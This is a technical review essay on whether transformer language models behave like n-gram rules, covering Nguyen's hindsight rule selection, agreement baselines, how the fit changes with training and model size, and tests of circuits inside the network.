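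After "Roxy loved to", the model and the rule both have "play" as their top token. The story continues with "climb", so this is one of the shared misses. The rule's pattern is ". * loved to", which has 279,605 matches. Roxy's name takes up two tokens, "R" and "oxy". The template drops one and replaces the other with a wildcard, so the pattern also matches sentences that begin "She loved to" or "He loved to", where the pronoun is a single token. The rule contains no information about Roxy being a rhinoceros, and its agreement with the model suggests that Roxy's identity hardly affects the model's top choice either.

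In the next sentence, the model predicts "would" after "She", while the rule predicts "climbed", which is the word in the story. The rule's pattern, "loved * climb * She", has 114 matches in the training set, and "climbed" is apparently the most common continuation. This still counts as a miss because the rule's prediction is compared with the model's, not with the story. After "found an", the model predicts "unusual", the rule predicts "old", and the story has "icy".

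A match can also rest on a single training example. After "She had", near the end of the excerpt, the optimal rule uses the pattern "an icy * * She had", which occurs only once in the training set and is followed there by "never". The model also predicts "never", and this match counts as much as the one at "upon", which has 1.4 million supporting examples.

Wikipedia also has easy stretches, but of a different kind. Nguyen gives the example of a list of swallows in Guyana that includes the Latin name *Pygochelidon cyanoleuca*, which his tokenizer splits into ten pieces. Once "Py" is in the context, the model and the optimal rule agree on the next eight pieces, using patterns with only 22 to 48 matches. A single rare name can thus contribute eight agreements to the average, although the only real uncertainty is which bird the list names next.

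The rules fail to predict Roxy's name even after the story has given it. When the name first appears, after "named R", the model and the optimal rule both predict "emy", which would make the name Remy. Several sentences later, the story reaches "One day, R". The model now predicts "oxy", but the optimal rule predicts "over", presumably from stories about a dog called Rover. That rule uses the pattern "day R", which has 63 matches. With the suffix ruleset, the optimal rule predicts "emy", as the model did before the name had appeared. The last mention of Roxy is 17 tokens back, too far for any rule that covers seven tokens.

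## Choosing the rule in hindsight or in advance

When Roxy's story reaches "She", the optimal rule uses a pattern that goes back to "loved", four tokens earlier. Someone who had the story and the count tables but not the model would have no reason to choose that pattern over "climb. She" or "She" alone, and different patterns often predict different next words.

This leads to the main objection to treating the agreement figures as evidence that transformers follow n-gram rules:

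1. If a model follows a set of rules, someone who knows the rules should be able to predict what the model will do.
2. The rules in the ruleset often disagree, so predicting the model requires knowing which rule applies.
3. The only method on offer for finding that rule uses the model's next-token distribution.
4. Anyone who has the distribution already knows the model's prediction.
5. So the agreement figures don't show that anyone could predict the model from the rules.

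Nguyen accepts this. He separates the form of a prediction (the function of the training data that gives roughly the same distribution) from selection (which function fits which context). He wanted to find out whether the form is simple "even if the mechanism for its rule selection remains hidden". In his terms, a description only needs a rule that fits, and he can choose that rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. An explanation would let someone "predict in advance why and when a particular rule approximates transformer predictions". He offers descriptions and leaves explanations to future work.

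Such a description would have failed, however the rules were selected, if no rule had come close to the model's predictions at most tokens. But it leaves open how hard it is to choose the right rule. If that choice takes a computation as large as the transformer, the rules explain very little.

### How much hindsight adds

The table shows top-1 agreement on the stories for rules with up to seven tokens of context. Each bit count is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, which is the most information needed to identify one rule. These counts are not Nguyen's. The last row is his extreme example from the previous section, a ruleset with one rule for every token in the vocabulary.

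| Choice of rule | Rules | Bits to name one (at most) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff, fixed in advance | 1 | 0 | 56.7% |
| Suffix length, in hindsight | 8 | 3 | 65.6% |
| Subgram ruleset, in hindsight | 128 | 7 | 71.1% |
| Full ruleset, in hindsight | 610 | 9.25 | 78.0% |
| One rule per vocabulary token, in hindsight | 32,678 | 15 | 100% |

The 8.9 points between backoff and the suffix ruleset come entirely from choosing the rule in hindsight. The full ruleset adds another 12.4 points. This may be because rules that skip tokens capture something real about how the model uses its context, or only because a longer list gives more chances of a good fit.

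The 56.7% figure is probably a low estimate of how well counts alone can predict Nguyen's model, because his method of choosing the rule in advance could be improved. Backoff always takes the longest match, even if it comes from a single sentence, and requiring a minimum number of matches would avoid that. For simplicity, Nguyen also left out the more refined n-gram models that engineers developed in the 1990s. The 78.0% figure is not a strict upper limit, because he chose the rule with the closest distribution even when another rule had the right top token.

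A rule fixed in advance, unlike the optimal rules, could serve as the fast model in speculative decoding. By the formula given earlier, the slower model would accept 53% of the backoff model's tokens on the stories and 40% on Wikipedia. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) tested n-gram models in this role on translation and story generation, and found far lower acceptance rates than for small neural networks. The n-gram models were still sometimes faster overall, because looking up a count takes so little time.

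### How much information the choice can carry

On the validation stories, Nguyen's model has an average loss of 1.11 nats, or 1.6 bits, per token. This is how much information someone who had the model's distribution would still need, on average, to identify the actual next token. Naming one of 610 rules can take 9.25 bits, nearly six times as much.

The two numbers measure different things, since the loss is measured on the actual text and the choice of rule gives information about the model's prediction. But the model's top token is probably easier to guess than the actual next word in the story, so a good predictor would usually need less than 1.6 bits to identify it. So the choice of rule could in principle supply all the information needed for a match, as it does in the last row of the table.

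The real contribution must be smaller, because choosing a rule takes 9.25 bits only if all 610 rules are equally likely. If one rule were the closest half of the time and the others shared the remaining half equally, naming the rule would take an average of 5.6 bits. The choice also excludes rules whose pattern never occurs in the training data.

The rules are probably used fairly evenly, at least in the suffix ruleset. In Nguyen's printout of Roxy's story, the closest suffix rule keeps one to seven tokens, and no length accounts for much more than a fifth of the lookups. At those frequencies, choosing the rule takes about 2.7 bits out of a possible 3, although one short story is a small sample.

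However, many of the rules to choose from give the same top token. After "Once upon a time", the closest suffix rule keeps only "upon a time", which has 1,258,881 matches. Nearly all of these follow "Once", so a rule that also kept "Once" would give almost the same distribution. To predict the top token correctly, we can pick any rule that gives it. If the rules that match a context give only four different top tokens, two bits are enough to choose among them, and if they all give the same one, no information is needed.

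Some of the choice might also be predictable from the context. A direct test would record the closest template at each token of some stories, train a small program to guess it from the context alone, and then measure agreement on new stories with the program choosing the template. Nguyen does not report such a test, but he published his datasets and n-gram statistics, so other researchers could run one.

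### Distance and the missing control

Nguyen distinguishes his rulesets from the one in the last row by the fact that their distance from the model falls. On the stories, it goes from 0.381 for the suffix ruleset to 0.274 for the full one.

This rules out the most trivial kind of flexibility. But the distance could not have risen, because each ruleset contains the smaller ones, and adding candidates can never make the closest one further away. Even 602 useless rules added to the suffix ruleset would lower the average distance or leave it unchanged. The evidence is therefore the size of the fall, which can only be judged by knowing how far the distance would fall with rules unrelated to the context.

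Random distributions over 32,678 tokens would rarely come close to the model's, so beating them would be too easy a test for the real rules. Real distributions from the wrong context would be a harder test. At "She" in Roxy's story, we could apply the same 610 templates to another story that had also just reached "She", and again choose the closest rule in hindsight. Many of those borrowed rules would put "was" or "would" near the top, as rules based on Roxy's story might. If the borrowed rules agreed with the model almost as often as the proper ones, most of the agreement would come from having so many rules to choose from. If the borrowed rules did little better than looking up "She" on its own, the other tokens in the patterns would matter.

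Nguyen reports no comparison of his rules with random or shuffled ones, and nobody else seems to have published one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a similar control to study how often GPT-4.1 and three Claude models give the same wrong answer to difficult multiple-choice questions. Models can share a wrong answer just because both tend to pick, say, the second option, so the test shuffled the answers while keeping each model's overall distribution of wrong ones. The real rate of shared wrong answers was above the shuffled rate for all three Claude models, clearly for two (p = 0.003 and 0.005) and less so for the third (p = 0.07), which had only 12 such questions.

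### Two good predictors of the same text

Even if someone could choose the rules in advance, high agreement between their predictions and the model's would not show that the model follows them. The model was trained on the same stories used to build the count tables, and any good predictor of those stories would predict "upon" after "Once".

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) describes two similar problems with explanations written in ordinary language. Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict a model's output. They learn little about the explanation from the observer's success if the explanation restates the output, or if the observer could have guessed the output from the input alone. Choosing the rule after seeing the model's prediction risks the first problem, and text that is easy to predict creates the second.

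In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) ran experiments where one language model had to predict the labels that a text classifier would assign. In one experiment, they replaced the class names with codes such as "Class_0", then added a trivial explanation that gave only each class's real name, such as "surgeon". This explanation scored higher than every serious method of explaining the classifier through concepts, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

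For predictors that are often right, some agreement is unavoidable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated. They would be expected to agree on at least 81% of questions. A common correction for chance is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

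which is 0 for unrelated predictors and 1 for perfect agreement. Nguyen's model is right about 69.6% of the tokens in the stories. If the optimal rule were right equally often and its mistakes were unrelated to the model's, both would be right on 48.4% of tokens and both wrong on 9.2%. Expected agreement would then be between 48.4% and 57.7%, depending on how often they made the same mistake. The observed 78.0% gives a k between 0.48 and 0.57.

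But we can't safely assume that two text predictors make unrelated mistakes, because the same tokens are easy for every good predictor. Two predictors could be right on exactly the same 69.6% of tokens and have nothing else in common, so agreement on the model's mistakes is more informative. Goel and colleagues cite an argument from image-recognition research that systems with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, and their own measure of similarity counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

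Nguyen does not report agreement on the model's mistakes separately. His averages only imply that the rule matches at least about a quarter of those mistakes on the stories, as calculated earlier. If the rule matched 90% of the model's correct predictions, it would have to match about half of the model's mistakes to reach 78.0% agreement overall.

His printout of Roxy's story allows a small count for the suffix ruleset. The model's top token is wrong at 16 of the 55 tokens, and the closest suffix rule predicts the same wrong token at 10 of them. Where the model is right, the rule agrees with it at 32 of 39 tokens. The rule therefore agrees with the model less often on mistakes, but still far more often than it would if their mistakes were unrelated, since any of thousands of tokens could be the wrong one.

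Most of these shared mistakes are unsurprising, though. The model and the rule both predict "there was" where the story has "there lived", "lived a little" where it has "lived a rhinoceros", and "loved to play" where it has "loved to climb". A human reader would probably guess the same words, which are wrong only because the story uses less common ones. "Emy" after "named R" is more interesting, since many names begin with R and another good predictor might have predicted a different one.

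Models also share mistakes in other tasks without one imitating the other. Poché and colleagues had language models predict a classifier's labels without seeing any of its output. The models knew only the task and the names of the classes, yet on several datasets they predicted over 70% of the labels correctly. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test examples, so the models must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares large numbers of models and finds that they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

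So agreement on mistakes needs a baseline as well, and a second transformer trained on the same stories would be a natural choice. Nguyen trained five such transformers, with the data in different orders, to measure how much their predictions vary. If an n-gram rule chosen in advance shared the first model's unusual mistakes more often than the second transformer did, easy text and shared training data could hardly explain the agreement.

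### Attempts to predict the choice

Nguyen finds that some rule's predictions tend to be close to the model's in contexts where his five transformers give similar predictions. This agreement between transformers helps predict where a rule will fit, but not which rule, and checking it requires training several transformers.

Ranjan and Venkitesh (2026), in *Hybrid Spark*, predict in advance whether a language model will agree with one particular rule. Their program searches the prompt and the text generated so far for the longest earlier occurrence of the last 5 to 15 tokens, and copies what came next. Before the model checks the copy, a simple formula estimates the probability that the model would choose the same token. For matches of fewer than 15 tokens, the estimate for the first copied token is

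h = σ(β + w·(n − 5) + δ·a),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and n is the length of the match. The value a is 1 if the next-best match continues with the same token or there is no other match, and 0 otherwise. For matches of 15 tokens, the formula also uses how much further back the copied text goes. Ranjan and Venkitesh fitted the coefficients once for each model, using its output on 764 general prompts, and the estimates carried over to code editing.

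Where the program found a match, the first token it copied was the same as Qwen3-4B's choice 76% of the time on general text and 88% on code edits. When the match went back more than 30 tokens, agreement was above 99%. So we can predict when a model will behave like an n-gram rule, at least for long repetitions within a prompt. The formula doesn't explain why, and it covers only one rule, whose counts come from the prompt. A similar formula for Nguyen's rules could use the number of matches for each pattern and whether the most specific rules agree.

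The transformer may also be combining several rules rather than following one. In the earlier example of "the tired dog", it gave "slept", "barked" and "ran" probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The closest rule, "the * dog", was at a distance of 0.15 and had the wrong top word. An equal mixture of the rules "the tired dog" and "the dog" gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which is only 0.10 away and has the right top word. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer attention circuit can produce mixtures of this kind, combining evidence from shorter and longer matches in the prompt much as classical n-gram models do. Mixtures chosen in hindsight would be even more flexible than single rules, so the weights have to be fixed beforehand. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* does this with a regression that uses the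 same weights for every token. Infini-gram also fixes its rule in advance, always using the longest match, and correctly predicts 47% of tokens in human-written text.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, managed to predict the weights of a mixture, though only for artificial tasks. In one task, each training sequence is a series of coloured balls from one of D urns, and the transformer has to predict the next ball. It could memorize the urns and work out which one the balls are probably from. Or it could ignore the training urns and go by the proportions of colours in the sequence so far, which amounts to counting single tokens in the prompt. They modelled the transformer's prediction as

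w·(memorizing prediction) + (1 − w)·(counting prediction), with w = σ(γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − C).

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorization, and C is a penalty for memorization's greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity from the compressed size of the code and data each strategy needs, raised to a power β. They fitted only the three numbers α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs, without looking at the weights. The formula also predicted the outputs for amounts of training and numbers of urns not used in the fitting. Across variants of the urn task, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97.

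This is an explanation in Nguyen's sense, since it gives a reason for the mixture and predicts it in advance. But w depends only on the task and the training, so it is the same for every token a given transformer predicts. The explanation therefore could not account for a model that behaves like one n-gram rule at one word and a different rule at the next.

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) study something closer to this kind of choice in *Selective Induction Heads*. In their artificial data, the earlier token that determines the next one differs between sequences, and the transformer must infer which one it is from the sequence itself. They describe a three-layer circuit that does this and prove that its choice approaches the statistically best one as evidence accumulates. In a children's story, the earlier word that matters most can change with every new token, which leaves much less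 evidence for each choice.

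## How agreement varies with training, size, architecture and data

Some predictions come much closer to an n-gram rule than others, and an average over a whole text hides the difference. To see which predictions come closer, Nguyen used the five 160-million-parameter transformers mentioned earlier, trained on the same stories in different orders.

### Which contexts are rule-like

He took about 6,000 seven-token sequences from the training set, some very common and some that occur only once, and compared the five models' predictions for each. Two quantities matter for a context C:

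V(C) = the average of d(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all pairs of models

D(C) = the average of d(pᵢ, r) over the five models, for the rule r that makes this average smallest

Here d is the variational distance, pᵢ is the next-token distribution of model i, and V is the model variance. D measures how well a single rule fits all five models, which is a stricter test than choosing a rule for each model separately. Nguyen used the suffix ruleset, which has only eight rules.

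If the average distance between two models (V) is large, the average distance from a model to any rule (D) cannot be small. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two models is at most the sum of their distances to the rule. Averaging this over all pairs gives V ≤ 2D, so D is at least V/2. For example, suppose one model gives "slept" a probability of 0.9 and "barked" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The models are 0.8 apart, so their average distance from any rule is at least 0.4.

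Nguyen found that the converse usually holds, so where V is low, D tends to be low as well. He calls this the approximation criterion, and it also applies to contexts that are rare in the training data. The five models could easily have agreed instead on a prediction that no suffix rule gives, for example because they all treat "the weary hound" like "the tired dog".

How often a context occurs predicts agreement with the rules less reliably. For very common sequences, the models' predictions are close to the counts for all seven tokens, as the training loss would suggest. For less common ones, the distances vary widely. Among sequences that occur only once, predictions range from nearly matching the one continuation in the data to hardly overlapping with it. Many predictions far from the seven-token rule are close to a shorter one, particularly where the models agree with each other. Nguyen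 interprets this as a form of backoff.

He also looked at how stories begin, because the training set has only 691 different two-token openings, few enough to check them all. These count the marker at the start of each story as a token. A rule can use the marker and the first word, the word alone, or the marker alone. For several openings, the model's predictions were far from the first rule but close to one of the others. Neither the frequency of the opening nor that of its word reliably indicated how close the best rule would be.

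Wikipedia gave nearly the same pattern, with about 6,800 contexts of six tokens each.

Some of the remaining distance at rare contexts comes from incomplete learning. Nguyen trained a transformer whose only input was the current token, so the best it could do was learn the bigram counts. Its predictions came much closer to those counts than an ordinary transformer's did, but they were still off for rare tokens. A poor match with a rule therefore does not prove that the model is computing something more sophisticated.

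The criterion is also limited for longer texts, because the test contexts were only six or seven tokens long, with no earlier text for the models to use. At "One day, R" in Roxy's story, five models would probably all predict "oxy", so their variance would be low even though her name last appears too far back for any of the rules to cover.

### How the match changes during training

Nguyen also measured the distance to the closest rule throughout training, using the full ruleset with different limits on context. Early in training, the distance generally falls. It then starts to rise for rules with up to four tokens of context, but keeps falling until the end of training for limits of six and seven tokens. The seven-token ruleset includes all the shorter rules, so the growing gap between the four-token and seven-token distances must come from rules that use more than four tokens of context.

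The closest rules also become better at predicting the actual next word, even after their distance from the model has stopped falling. The count tables don't change during training, so this improvement can come only from choosing different rules. The rules are chosen by comparison with the model's distribution, so a better model leads to better choices. The improvement is therefore evidence more of the model's progress than of the rules' predictive power.

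Too much training can undo some of what a model has learned about short contexts. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for ten passes over the stories, long enough for its loss on new stories to rise while its loss on the training stories kept falling. When he gave the model only the last two to seven tokens of each context, its loss eventually rose on both new stories and training stories. Nguyen's explanation is that the model was using its capacity to memorise long contexts, which left less of it for statistics about shorter ones. He proposes stopping training when the short-context loss begins to rise, which can be detected without held-out text.

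Model variance also changes during training, and it doesn't always fall as models improve. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five training runs of Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using KL divergence instead of variational distance. Pythia is a family of open transformers whose developers saved copies of each model at many points in training.

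| Training steps | How similar the runs are | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | little change | giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | rapidly more similar | learning overall token frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | rapidly less similar | starting to use context |
| after 2,000 | slowly more similar again, especially in larger models | using more of the context |

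The models' loss fell steadily throughout training, so between steps 256 and 2,000 their predictions improved while becoming less alike. The smallest models differed from each other about as much at the end of training as at the start. The runs were most alike around when their predictions resembled those of the unigram rule, the simplest n-gram rule, which ignores context.

Nguyen suggests that predictions with high variance can be treated as noise. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the runs agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their agreement on rare tokens was lower at the end of training than at the beginning. If Nguyen's criterion holds for these models, n-gram rules probably fit the grammatical words of a text better than the words that determine what it is about, and treating those words as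 noise would leave out much of what a reader cares about.

### Word frequency, 5-grams and similarity of meaning

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tracked a similar development across many more models. They analysed 1,418 model instances, each a snapshot of one training run at one point.

| Family | Architecture | Parameters | Runs at each size | Training text |
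|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | 10 up to 410 million, 1 above | The Pile |
| Open-GPT2 | transformer | 117 and 345 million | 4 | OpenWebText |
| Parc | transformer, Mamba and RWKV | 160, 130 and 169 million | 6 | OpenWebText |

Mamba and RWKV are alternatives to the transformer. They read a text in order and carry information forward in a fixed-size memory instead of using attention.

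The researchers recorded the log-probability that each model gave to each of about 78,000 words, given the words before it, in English web sentences that were not in the models' training data. They also calculated n-gram probabilities for the same words, using sequences of one to five words and stupid backoff. During training, the log-probabilities in every model family correlated best first with single-word frequencies, then with bigram probabilities, then with trigram probabilities, and so on up to five words. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

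These measures overlap, since a common word also tends to have a high 5-gram probability. To separate their effects, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression to each instance:

log p(word) ≈ b₀ + b₁·log(word frequency) + b₂·log(5-gram probability) + b₃·(similarity to context)

The last term measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. It compares the word's vector with the average vector of its context, so "pilot" scores higher in a sentence about aeroplanes. The vectors come from software separate from the language model.

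The weights went through the same phases in every model. First, the weight on word frequency, b₁, rose sharply from about zero, while the weight on 5-gram probability, b₂, dipped slightly below zero. Then b₁ fell and b₂ rose, and both levelled off. Larger models ended up with a smaller b₁ and a larger b₂. But b₁ never fell back to zero, so fully trained models still give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts alone would predict.

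R², the share of the variation in log-probability that the regression explains, peaked early in training, when b₁ was at its highest. The peak was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model. The often-quoted "up to 98%" describes this stage, when the models had learned which words are common but made little use of context. R² then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and fell the most in the largest ones, but it never went below 0.5 after the first steps of training. The larger models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during this decline, which suggests that they had learned something the regression's three terms do not capture.

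Even an R² of 0.98 would not mean 98% agreement on the most probable word, because the regression estimates the probability of one given word without ranking it against the alternatives. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 nats, an R² of 0.98 leaves a typical error of 3 × √0.02 = 0.42 nats, or a factor of about 1.5 in probability. In the earlier example, where a model gave "slept" 0.45 and "barked" 0.40, the two words differ by only 0.12 nats, so an error of that size could easily reverse their order. With an R² of 0.5, the typical error is 2.1 nats, or a factor of 8.

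The regression doesn't choose a rule for each word in hindsight, as Nguyen's optimal-rule method does, and it fitted about 39,000 new words almost as well. But it has separate weights for each model instance. One of its three terms is also about meaning, so some of the variation it explains has nothing to do with n-grams.

Replacing the n-gram counts with counts from the other training corpus made little difference to the fit. Much of the fit therefore seems to come from regularities of English that both corpora share, so it is only weak evidence that a model follows the counts in its own training data.

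Mamba and RWKV do not use attention, but they go through the same phases as transformers. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from the three Parc architectures had correlations of at least 0.93 with each other. Nguyen modelled his templates on attention, but the resemblance to n-grams probably has more to do with the task of predicting text. However, the Mamba and RWKV models were small and had trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

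Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models can give very different probabilities and still have a correlation close to 1, if one has sharper distributions than the other. The high correlations are therefore consistent with the divergence between training runs in their results.

### Checks on the order of learning

Both studies find that short contexts come before long ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested this order without using n-gram counts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mixed text and tracked the loss at individual tokens in held-out text. The loss at a given token usually stays level for a while, drops within a short period of training and then stays level again. They described this with the curve

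loss(t) ≈ loss after + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))],

where t is the training step, σ is an S-shaped function that goes from 0 to 1, λ sets how sudden the drop is, and τ is its midpoint. They call τ the learning time.

For each token, they also found the shortest context that gives the model 90% of the predictive performance it has with the full context. On average, the model learned tokens that need only a short context earlier, and the average learning time kept rising with context length, up to contexts of more than 256 tokens. This supports the order that Nguyen found, on far more varied text, and shows that learning continues well beyond the seven tokens his rules cover. It doesn't show that the model uses counts at any stage, because a token can depend on only three words of context without the prediction matching any three-word rule.

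Artificial languages allow a more exact test. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) generated sentences from a grammar with three rounds of expansion, each replacing every symbol with two or three others. The vocabulary has eight tokens, and the transformer has to predict the last token of the sentence. Because Parley designed the grammar, he could calculate the loss of an ideal predictor that uses only the two preceding tokens.

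In the test sentences every symbol expands into three, and the last two tokens leave about two possible endings. A predictor given that the tokens belong to a group of three would have a loss of about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The training sentences also contain groups of two, however, and the last two tokens don't show which kind of group they belong to. This adds about 0.75 × ln 2, for a total of 1.21 nats. The transformer's loss matched this total early in training. It fell to about 0.69 nats once the model could recognise the preceding group, then further as the model used more of the sentence's structure. A matching loss is stronger evidence of a trigram stage than a correlation is, but Parley's grammar makes nearby tokens especially informative, which favours learning short contexts before longer ones.

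There is also a theoretical reason why training might pause at such a stage. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers: Sub-n-grams Are Near-stationary Points* (2025) concerns tasks where the model has to learn n-gram statistics from the prompt. It connects to a wider finding that models on such tasks often stop improving for a while before they acquire a new ability. At a near-stationary point, small adjustments to the weights hardly change the loss, so a model that has learned a shorter n-gram gets little guidance towards a longer one.

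*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) argues that models learn "global" patterns before "local" ones, which sounds like the opposite order. Its artificial sentences contain one word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. The 40 P words and the 40 Q words each fall into four groups of ten, and words from each P group always precede words from the matching Q group. A bigram table would therefore be enough to predict the Q word's group from the P word.

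The transformers learned such a table in stages. They first learned that some Q word follows a P word, and spread the probability over all 40 Q words, including the 30 that never followed that P word in training. Later they narrowed the prediction to the correct half of the Q words, and finally to the correct group of ten. In one run, these stages were complete by steps 24,000, 69,000 and 134,000. A hundred other models learned the categories in the same order.

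"Global" here refers to broad categories of words, not to distant context, so the result is compatible with learning short contexts first. But it calls into question whether an early model that relies on the last word is using bigram counts. The first-stage predictions are closer to the class-based n-grams of Brown and colleagues, which treat all members of a category alike. A correlation with bigram probabilities, such as the one Michaelov and colleagues measured, could be high in either case. However, these transformers had a single layer and represented each word with only four numbers, so they may have been too small to learn the finer distinctions sooner.

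### The effect of model size

Nguyen trained models of three sizes for one pass over each dataset. The table also includes his main TinyStories model, which he trained for four passes. The agreement and distance figures are for the full ruleset, with rules selected by variational distance.

| Text and model | Model's accuracy on the text | Agreement, M = 1 | Agreement, M = 7 | Distance, M = 1 | Distance, M = 7 |
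|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 160 million | 63.2% | 31.4% | 77.9% | 0.692 | 0.275 |
| Stories, 420 million | 65.9% | 30.7% | 77.9% | 0.711 | 0.274 |
| Stories, 1.4 billion | 66.9% | 30.5% | 78.2% | 0.718 | 0.274 |
| Stories, 160 million, four passes | 69.6% | 30.0% | 78.0% | 0.738 | 0.274 |
| Wikipedia, 160 million | 50.0% | 25.9% | 63.8% | 0.737 | 0.397 |
| Wikipedia, 420 million | 52.3% | 24.7% | 64.3% | 0.753 | 0.391 |
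| Wikipedia, 1.4 billion | 54.9% | 24.3% | 65.0% | 0.768 | 0.388 |

Larger models are more accurate and match rules that use one token of context less closely, but their match with seven-token rules hardly changes. More training has much the same effect as more parameters. When rules are selected by L-infinity distance, agreement falls very slightly with model size, from 79.6% to 79.3% on the stories and from 67.8% to 67.7% on Wikipedia.

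The stable figures at M = 7 have two possible explanations. Larger models may make better use of the same kind of statistics, or 610 rules may be enough to find a good match for any competent model. Results for the backoff model at each size would help decide between these explanations, because that model does not choose its rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. However, Nguyen compares sizes only for the full ruleset.

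Nguyen's models also cover a narrow range of sizes. The largest has about nine times as many parameters as the smallest, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, 125 times as many as Nguyen's largest. Michaelov and colleagues studied a wider range, up to 12 billion parameters, and the fit of their three-term regression worsened with size.

Findings differ on whether larger models depend more or less on 5-grams. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 sentence beginnings for which at least 100 people each had typed the next word. They ranked the possible next words by 5-gram score and by the probabilities from Pythia models. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. In Michaelov and colleagues' regression,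 however, 5-gram probability had a greater weight for larger models.

Part of the difference may come from the source of the n-gram counts. Jacobs and Grobol counted n-grams in Wikipedia, not in the models' training data, and psycholinguists wrote the test sentences for experiments. Many of the five-word sequences in such sentences probably never occur in Wikipedia, so with backoff a "5-gram score" may often be a bigram or trigram score. If so, the falling correlation would fit the finding that larger models move away from short n-grams.

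One example shows how predictions can change with model size. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", a 160-million-parameter model's five most probable continuations include "new", which often follows "a" but has nothing to do with bees. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model's top five, "new" is gone and "colony" appears.

Removing duplicate passages from The Pile before training lowered the models' correlation with the 5-gram scores, and lowered it more in small models. Repeated text therefore seems to make a model more n-gram-like, although the experiment measured this only against counts from Wikipedia.

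### Text and models that nobody has tested

No published study appears to apply Nguyen's rulesets to a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters, to computer code or to a language other than English. Published studies also don't seem to apply them to models with instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable answers, or to models trained to reason through problems step by step. Most current uses of language models fall within these gaps.

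Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. The Pile is public, and Michaelov and colleagues have already looked up word sequences in it for models of up to 12 billion parameters, so testing the suffix ruleset on those models looks feasible. Rules with wildcards would need many more lookups. For a model that has learned to reason through reinforcement learning, it isn't obvious which text the count tables should come from, because the model learns partly from text that it wrote itself during training.

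Agreement may vary a good deal between kinds of text, though the evidence is indirect. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiment, the average learning time was earliest for books, papers and general web text, followed by mathematics and factual knowledge, then reasoning and question answering, and finally code. Chinese tokens were learned slightly later than English ones, possibly because of how the tokenizer splits them or the mix of training data. Tokens learned later often need longer context, so rules limited to seven tokens might fit code less well than ordinary prose. But code also contains many fixed phrases, and learning time alone can't show how well the rules fit it.

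The closest thing to a test outside ordinary text is *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which uses invented languages. One prompt describes a language without pronouns, in which the verb comes last and takes an ending such as "-qw" for the past tense, and asks for a translation. The study used Infini-gram to find the most probable next token in each of eight training corpora. For most of the language rules tested, none of the corpora gave a token that was part of the correct answer, and languages less like English tended to have shorter matches in the data. When a model answers such a prompt correctly, this kind of lookup usually can't explain its answer. The result isn't directly comparable with Nguyen's percentages, though, because the check didn't involve choosing among hundreds of templates in hindsight.

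## Evidence of n-gram rules inside the network

A model's outputs can match a rule's predictions even if the model doesn't compute the rule, just as a calculator can give the correct answer to 7 times 8 by looking it up in a stored table instead of multiplying. To find out whether the model computes the rule, researchers have to change something inside the network and measure the effect.

### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

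A part of a network is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour without the rest of the network. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, point out that a part can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If a part performs only one step of a calculation, the calculation fails without it, but the part can't do the whole calculation alone. If two parts can each do the whole calculation, either is sufficient, and removing only one changes nothing.

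Removing a component often means replacing its output with something uninformative. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) replaces the output with its average over many inputs, a method called mean ablation, to study how models match verbs to their subjects. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model prefers "are" to "is". A component counts as necessary if mean ablation reduces this preference to nearly zero. It counts as sufficient if replacing its output with the one it produces on a paired sentence, here "The key to the cabinet", moves the model's preference towards "is".

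Chang and Bergen use a stricter definition of sufficiency. During a swap, the rest of the network keeps running and may be causing most of the effect, so they switch it off and check what the part they are testing does alone.

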